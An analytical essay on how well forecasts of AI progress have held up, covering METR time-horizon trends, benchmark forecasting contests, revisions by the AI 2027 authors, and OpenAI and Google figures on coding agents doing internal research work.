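It is hard to say how much difference the target made. It can't be the reason that exponential progress exists, because hard drives, plastics and many other products without Moore's roadmap also became exponentially cheaper. It might have made progress steadier by giving the industry a common schedule. Transistor prices were less erratic than usual for a technology that improved so fast, with a K of 0.24 where Farmer and Lafond's relation predicts 0.40. But hard drives were also steadier than predicted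 (0.32 against 0.46), and memory chips, which came from the same industry as other transistors, were not (0.38 against 0.36). These figures are therefore only weak evidence that the target helped.

A target can't keep a trend going indefinitely, because companies have to be able to afford the improvements and the improvements have to be physically possible. Nagy and colleagues cite research showing that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which suggests that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over shorter ones.

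### Applying the formula to deep learning

The formula requires a measure that means the same thing over time. A kilowatt-hour is a good unit because it is the same now as it was in 1960. Televisions have changed since then, but Farmer and Lafond included them anyway and accepted the extra noise. In deep learning, OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of code is probably the closest equivalent to a kilowatt-hour, but hardly anyone would pay for lower loss itself. METR's time horizon is closer to something people want, but METR has had to add new tasks as the old ones became too easy for models, and this alone shortened the measured doubling time. Applying the formula to these horizons would mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

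A forecast from a time trend alone also assumes that investment will continue roughly as before, supplying the money and chips for ever larger training runs. If progress follows something like Wright's law, it will slow when investment does. It is hard to estimate from past data how much it would slow, because production of the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied rarely fell significantly. Farmer and Lafond suspect that production departs from exponential growth more readily than cost does. A slowdown in investment is a particular concern for AI, where total chip supply is growing only half as fast as the largest training runs.

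Forecasts can allow for changes in methods if future changes are about as large and frequent as past ones. The 53 technologies had breakthroughs and setbacks too, and Farmer and Lafond left them in the data, so their results already include the errors these caused. But a short record can be very misleading about how large and frequent changes are. For example, OpenAI's loss barely moved for much of the time before its sharp fall in 2026, so a forecaster who had estimated K from the quiet years would have made the bounds much too narrow.

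AI-assisted research would be a bigger problem, because the formula assumes a constant drift. If faster research kept raising the drift, forecast errors could grow faster than the formula predicts, and most of them would be in the same direction.

METR's confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about how fast models have improved so far, but they don't account for these possible future shocks.

Applying Farmer and Lafond's relation to METR's original trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months, gives a rough guide to the size of the errors. K would be about 0.92. A forecast based on five past yearly changes would be off by a factor of about 2.7 after one year and 4.7 after two, even without correlated shocks. This estimate is speculative, because none of the 53 technologies improved that fast and the relation was fitted to prices rather than horizons.

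The result so far is within those bounds. Fifteen months after GPT-5, METR's estimated time horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about 2.4 times as long as the original trend implied, but much closer to what the faster trend since 2023 implied. The shorter record gave the better forecast, at least this once, which suggests that the underlying rate had changed. In Farmer and Lafond's data, by contrast, forecasts became more accurate as they used more years of history, up to the 16 years tested, as one would expect if each technology's underlying rate stayed about the same.

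## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Since 2021, researchers, professional forecasters and traders have published dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress, and many of the dates have passed. Forecasts for 2022 were mostly too low, several prominent forecasts for 2025 were too high, and most forecasts for 2026 are turning out too low again.

### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest to forecast the best AI results on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays them according to their accuracy, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first forecasts with the results.

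| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding video | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

When the contest began, the record on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in a year, but it rose by 43. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, whose group created the benchmark. They had given very little probability to the actual results on MATH and MMLU.

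Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain some of their overconfidence. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 with software that didn't have this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would beat Google's 2022 score.

The size of the error was partly due to luck. Google announced the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast for a single date can be much too high or much too low.

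The forecasters also had hardly any trend to extrapolate. One reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that the only MATH results available in mid-2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had answered without writing out their reasoning. The reader argued that the forecasters should have given a much wider range because they had so little evidence, and cited LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

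Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the second round, with his reasons, in July 2022. In June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the result on MMLU was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. He had listed the improvements he could foresee on MATH, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and thought they could easily add 14 points. Most of them happened, and the gain was a little larger than that, partly because he had forgotten that new models would also train on more data.

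Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranks his own forecasts and those of the crowd forecasting site Metaculus about equal at the top. He places AI experts from a separate tournament next, then that tournament's superforecasters (generalists with strong track records), and the forecasting site Hypermind last. Hypermind's median forecast for the MMLU benchmark was 72.5%, though Steinhardt calculated that combining two models that existed at the time would already score 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters may have known too little about current research.

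The separate tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, a score GPT-4 passed a year before the forecast date. They raised their forecasts after taking Minerva into account. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result doesn't contradict Steinhardt's ranking for AI benchmarks.

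### Forecasts that were too high for 2025

Ajeya Cotra registered forecasts for 2025 in December 2024 and scored them a year later on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after her forecast, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from about 2% to 24%.

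Her forecast for revenue was much too low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $17 billion a year by December 2025, and the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the 2024 figure the organisers gave her, which was $4.5 billion. A friend of hers thought it was about $6.4 billion. The same growth from that figure would have led to a forecast of about $24 billion, with roughly half the error.

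Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had also seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explains that such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. Eight hours was not Greenblatt's central forecast, but he had expected more improvement than he saw. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, without a very large jump in ability. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

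The largest error came from a curve published with *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. According to a reply to tdo, its superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 27 minutes, so the curve was too high by a factor of nine. A plain exponential would have been much closer. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in February 2025 gives about 42 minutes by the end of the year, too high by a factor of 1.6.

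### Forecasts of the time horizon at the end of 2026

In late 2025, a METR employee informally polled about a dozen colleagues on how long the best model's 50% horizon would be a year later. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32, which implies a median of about 22 hours. They also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable measure.

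On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between about 15 and 40 hours. Her estimate was higher than the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, because growth might have sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

The 12-hour figure had a very wide interval, so Cotra also used other evidence. According to her, METR's tasks included 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She also had a theoretical reason to expect longer horizons: people can divide a month-long project into parts much more easily than an hour of debugging, so an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of almost any size.

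The latest measurement is METR's November estimate of about 40 hours, or a working week, for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares it with these forecasts and with simple extrapolations. Greenblatt's row uses the doubling time of about 170 days that he expected after seeing GPT-5, adjusted for METR's newer tasks. The last three rows start from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes and use METR's doubling times from its original tasks.

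| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Horizon | Forecast divided by 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's doubling time, August 2025 | 28 hours | 0.7 |
| METR staff, late 2025 | about 22 hours | 0.55 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | 0.6 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours | over 2.5 |
| Trend since 2019, doubling every 196 days | 20 hours | 0.5 |
| Trend since 2023, doubling every 165 days | 26 hours | 0.65 |
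| Trend since 2024, doubling every 109 days | 62 hours | 1.55 |

So far, Cotra's original forecast is closer than her correction. The original was too low by about three quarters of a doubling, and the correction is too high by at least one and a third doublings. A stronger model could still appear before the end of December, but at the recent pace the record would be only about 50 hours by then.

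Traders on a small play-money prediction market were more cautious. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) shows a 69% chance that the longest horizon of any model released by the end of August would be under 12 hours, and a 15% chance of 16 hours or more. The midpoint of these odds was just above the 8 hours that a seven-month doubling time implied. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

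The early-2026 prediction that growth would return to one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027 still has a year left, but growth has shown no sign of slowing yet. The horizon grew about 7.5-fold between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, released at most a year later, so it doubled about every four months or faster.

Cotra also forecast that Epoch AI's capability index would reach 169 by the end of 2026, by extending its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. In August, the AI Futures Project put the index at 161 and growth at 15 points a year, which would lead to about 167. This forecast therefore seems to be doing better than her forecast of the horizon. (GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score is on Anthropic's version of the index, so it doesn't settle the question.)

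Some of her predictions were about particular tasks. She thought that at the end of 2026 AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By November, OpenAI's chief scientist was describing groundbreaking mathematical results from one of its models, so this prediction was wrong. But she had given each of five such predictions a probability of about 80% and expected one of them to fail.

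### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the wave opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

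If the horizon had doubled every 207 days, the rate in METR's original study, from the day the survey opened, it would have reached 3.5 hours by the end of December. The panel's medians almost exactly match that figure. The 131-day doubling time that METR had published in January would have led to 5.8 hours.

If the ratio between GPT-6 Astra's 80% and 50% horizons is typical of the models METR has measured, its 80% horizon would be roughly 7 to 10 hours, two to three times as long as the panel expected.

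LEAP also asked when a model would reach eight hours at 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about right, a model may have reached that level already. Going from 3.4 hours, the experts' other median, to 8 hours takes only one and a quarter doublings, so taking until 2030 would mean a doubling time of well over two years. Medians from separate questions don't have to lie on one curve, but these suggest that many experts expected growth to slow sharply almost immediately.

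The panel's long-range views have changed more slowly. LEAP panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, and their median year for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. Nobody can score these answers yet, and they're easy to misread because they are partly predictions of what other panelists will think. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, because of how it presented a question of this type.

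### How the *AI 2027* authors changed their dates

The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts in public more often than almost anyone else. When the scenario came out, its main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. Other members had later medians, and one suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the outcomes they expected.

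Later forecasts use more precise milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
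|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April 2026 change came largely from METR's data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is unrelated to how fast horizons grow, and it shortens the wait by more than one and a half doublings.

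None of the dates in the table can be scored yet, but the scenario's predictions for 2025 can. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on the averaging method, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% from the start. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's help to researchers was only 17% of what the team had predicted. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded what the scenario predicted.

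By August, the team had become dissatisfied with forecasting from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be. They prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the model forecasts an automated coder in May 2028.

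Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

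The new dates rely heavily on one uncertain estimate of the speed-up. If the true speed-up is near the low end of METR's range, the August model was much less wrong than it seems. The team also reran that model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. But those are the model's most unusual histories, and a model that assigned such a low probability to the present may not be a good guide to what follows. The team's simpler extrapolations, of quantities such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

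### Where the errors came from

The clearest cases of a wrong curve are *AI 2027*'s line for 2025, which steepened far too early, and the logistic fit to METR's data, which levelled off too early. The 2026 forecasts from the METR staff, the prediction market and LEAP had a milder version of the problem, because they were all close to a seven-month doubling time, which averages years of slower growth with the faster growth since 2024.

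New methods caused the sudden forecasting errors on MATH and FrontierMath. In both cases, the record-breaking models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Forecasters could have allowed for a jump without knowing what would cause it, but few made their ranges wide enough. Reasoning models probably also contributed to the errors for 2026, since the faster trend began at about the time they arrived. Forecasters in 2025 had little data to show whether that trend would last.

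Other errors come from the measurement itself. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic mistake in METR's human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Every forecast in the table except Cotra's correction is within that factor of the latest measurement, so such a mistake could account for the whole difference. Because the forecasts are all compared with the same measurement, a mistake in it would affect them all in the same way. The number of low forecasts is therefore not much evidence that forecasters in general were too cautious.

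The choice of tasks can make an even larger difference. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A working year is about fifty times as long as METR's latest estimate, but both figures could be right because they cover different tasks. Scores on MATH were also hard to compare. Soon after the contest recorded 69.6%, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a program that runs code, but the contest's rules excluded calculators.

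### Extrapolation and expert judgment

Extrapolation predicted the 2026 horizon slightly better than the experts did, but only when it used recent data. The trend since 2023 gave 26 hours, which was closer to the result than Cotra's 24 or the METR staff's 22. The trend since 2019 gave 20 hours and was worse than both. Choosing where the trend starts is a judgment, and in January 2026 that choice could move the forecast from 20 hours to 62. Given the uncertainty in METR's estimates, a two-hour difference between an expert's forecast and a trend line's means little.

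Judgment was more useful when it drew on specific knowledge. Steinhardt did well on MATH by listing improvements that researchers could make within the year, when there were almost no earlier results to fit a trend line to. Cotra's small upward adjustment in January also helped. Her much larger adjustment in March has overshot so far, as did the expectations of very fast progress in 2025. Both followed a striking new result or a plausible argument for acceleration, and the existing trend was closer each time.

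Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to tell whether an adjustment improved a forecast. An earlier model of his predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond an automated coder, in December 2028. He distrusted the model and forecast 2030 instead. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate, but in November he forecast a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, for 2027. If that forecast is right, he should have kept the model's date or moved it earlier.

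The ranges held up better than the central forecasts. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is at the upper edge of Cotra's range, and METR's staff had put the chance of a result that high at a little under 29%. All the one-year forecasts of the 2026 horizon were off by no more than a factor of about 2.7, the typical error that Farmer and Lafond's relation suggests.

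## AI on real work inside OpenAI and Google

Most of these forecasts concern METR's time horizon, which is measured on benchmark tasks. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how AI does with the work of their own research staff, and the horizons there are far shorter. Naam concluded that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. The figures clearly show that the charts overstate what AI can do now, though by less than Naam's headline ratios imply. The evidence that the charts are misleading about the rate of improvement is weaker.

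### The companies' figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code with little supervision. OpenAI estimated how long a person would have taken to do the tasks its researchers gave to agents, and how often the agents succeeded without human help. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

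Success varied a lot with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, both for August to mid-October. The "jagged frontier" in the report's subtitle refers to this unevenness.

It also makes the rise since March harder to interpret. If researchers delegated only these two types of work, and the share of monitoring grew from 20% to 50%, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The bias could also go the other way, since people tend to give a tool harder tasks once it starts to work.

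The researchers use the agents heavily. In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, eleven times as much as before. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

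In interviews, though, researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some direct evidence that AI contributed to the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. AI's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't explain how the fall began, because the loss curve had already bent in February, long before that model came out. OpenAI's overall view is that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

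Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. It finds that AI is automating some components of the work, with people still involved.

### Naam's comparison

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, predicted early on that solar power and batteries would become cheap, so he is hardly a general sceptic of exponential trends. But he was already sceptical of recursive self-improvement in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). On 21 November he used the companies' figures to test the charts that people cite as evidence for it.

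He compared horizons at 80% success. For the models the companies were using, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available anywhere on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off than the benchmark estimates for the models in use, with ratios of 111 and 114.

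The benchmark horizons in this comparison are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon rise closely together, so a line fitted to the models that have both measurements gives an estimated horizon for a model that has only an ECI score.

Small errors in the slope of that line cause large errors in the estimated horizon. Suppose a model scores 20 points above the models used to fit the line. If six points correspond to one doubling, its horizon is about 10 times as long as theirs. At five points per doubling it is 16 times as long, and at seven it is about 7 times as long. The result also depends on the 80% horizon staying at the same fraction of the 50% horizon, but that fraction varies between models.

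The table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates as a rough check on the other side of the comparison. It treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
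| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, so his estimate of the internal horizon for OpenAI seems reasonable. But 16 minutes is an extrapolation, because neither group includes tasks shorter than two hours.

A ratio of 33 also sounds larger than the difference in success rates behind it. METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. For a model with that horizon, METR's formula predicts success on about 90% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46%. Because success falls so gradually with task length, halving the success rate shortens the horizon by far more than half.

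### The objections

In an addendum, Naam takes up three objections to his comparison, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert from. This matters less for the ratio of 33 than for the ratio of 133. METR's direct estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If OpenAI's agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, that estimate supports the lower ratio without a conversion from the ECI. By the same comparison, 26.7 hours looks about three or four times too long, so the ratios based on it deserve little confidence.

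Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed. But nostalgebraist pointed out that Anthropic's ECI scores have been rising faster than OpenAI's since late 2025. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's rate of success without help. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

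If Anthropic is ahead, that could explain why the best available model beats OpenAI's internal figure by so much, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's benchmark results with its own internal results. There is also little sign that Claude avoids this gap. METR (2026) cites a survey from the launch of Mythos Preview, in which only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it. METR adds that such answers are hard to turn into a measure of acceleration.

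The objection that some internal tasks are impossible for anyone is stronger for a comparison at 80% success. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite as far as it can, but real research includes experiments that can't work and requests that nobody could fulfil without asking a question. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 1 in METR's formula, the 94% horizon is a quarter as long as the 80% horizon, so the measured horizon would be a quarter of what it would be without the impossible tasks. If 20% or more were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon, however good the agent was.

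Impossible tasks are unlikely to account for the whole gap. About half of the tasks would have to be impossible to bring a 90% success rate on three-hour tasks down to 46%. That seems too many for work that researchers chose to delegate, unless every task that needed a clarification counts as impossible. OpenAI could check by giving a sample of the tasks to people under the same conditions. People might not do very well either. Epoch AI notes that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks, although some lacked the right expertise or gave up early because of how METR paid them.

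OpenAI and METR also seem to time different people, which may matter even more. OpenAI's estimates seem to be for researchers who know their own projects, while METR times skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. At 50% success, METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is 40 hours, about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures. The difference in people could therefore explain much of the gap, or all of it if newcomers take 18 times as long.

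This doesn't make the common reading of METR's chart correct. Employers want to know how AI compares with their existing staff, and the shorter horizon is the right measure for that.

### Controlled studies of programming

The companies' figures come from whatever work people chose to delegate to AI. METR avoided that problem in early 2025 by running a randomised trial. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on the large open-source projects in the study for about five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

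The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their misjudgment is a reason for caution about surveys like OpenAI's, in which researchers say how much they value their agents.

At the time of the trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark. The trial doesn't contradict that, because it measured how fast developers worked with AI rather than whether the AI could finish tasks alone. But it shows that a model with a horizon of about an hour can still slow down the people using it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the rest.

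The trial is a poor guide to current tools. METR began a larger one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and described the results in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

By then METR was also having trouble running the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if it meant giving up AI on half their tasks, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the data were too biased to show by how much. It decided to change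 the experiment's design.

In another study, from March 2026, METR examined whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. The code consisted of AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real repairs to open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 of these changes and decided whether they would accept them. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers weren't told which changes were written by AI.

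The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, all of which the projects had originally accepted, so they were stricter or less consistent than the original reviewers. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The rejected changes had poor code quality, broke other parts of the program, or didn't properly fix the problem.

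The sample was small, with four reviewers from three projects, and the models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The AI also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after getting comments. The study therefore measures how much test scores overstate the amount of work that is ready to use, and provides less evidence about what an agent could achieve after feedback.

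### Why the results come apart

Some of the difference comes from which tasks people choose. Epoch AI describes a calculation by its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu that applies METR's approach to chess. It would have given the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, but nobody would have concluded that computers could do a day's office work. METR's software tasks represent useful work much better than chess does, but they are still a narrow sample of it.

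Missing context matters even in short tasks. In 2025, language models could write a reasonable email faster than any person, yet people still wrote their own. To answer a message about a possible job, an AI would have to know whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free to talk. A reply about a project might depend on a conversation that nobody recorded. Giving an AI this information can mean changing how an office keeps its records, which raises privacy problems. The need for context also prevents a person from simply dividing a large job into one-minute pieces for AI to do, because someone has to know how the pieces fit together.

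METR's benchmark removes most of this difficulty by putting everything the model needs into the instructions, and it defines what counts as success. Researchers also have to decide what to try and when a result is good enough, and METR has found models weaker at such judgments. Monitoring training runs is closer to a benchmark in this respect, since people can usually tell from the numbers when a run has gone wrong. That may be one reason agents did so much better at it than at writing serving code, which has to be fast, reliable and compatible with a large existing system.

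Reliability matters because somebody has to find the failures. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the researcher does the task by hand if the attempt fails. Delegating the task then saves 3p − 1 hours on average, where p is the agent's chance of success. The researcher would lose about 19 minutes per task at OpenAI's March rate of 23% and save about 23 minutes at the October rate of 46%. If checking took only ten minutes, delegating would have saved time in March too.

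The time spent checking a model's work can thus explain why developers in 2025 became slower with a fairly capable model. In the example, the model saves no time until its success rate passes 33%, and every further point then saves more. Greater use of agents at OpenAI is consistent with the company having passed such a threshold for many tasks, though falling prices, new models or encouragement from managers could also have increased use.

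### Level and growth rate

Naam also concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or the extrapolated benchmark trend predicted. This is consistent with the table above, where the implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30% between March and October. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have nearly quadrupled.

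But growth at 50% success was much faster in the same data. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original one of seven months. The 50% figure is a more reliable basis for a growth rate because it lies close to the tasks OpenAI measured, while the 80% figure depends on the exact slope of the curve. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 50% horizon would hardly change, but the 80% horizon would more than double, from 16 to 36 minutes, even though the agents had done worse.

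Reliability may still be improving slowly, but a fixed share of impossible or badly explained tasks would also produce this pattern. Better models would succeed more often on long tasks, while their success rate on short ones would not rise much above 80%. Progress at 80% would then depend on researchers giving better instructions as well as on the models.

The studies of programming are inconclusive. In the code-acceptance study, the share of changes that maintainers would accept rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but the difference was only weakly significant. METR's earlier comparison of messy and clean tasks found similar rates of improvement on both. The two developer trials suggest real improvement within about a year, but they don't give a reliable rate.

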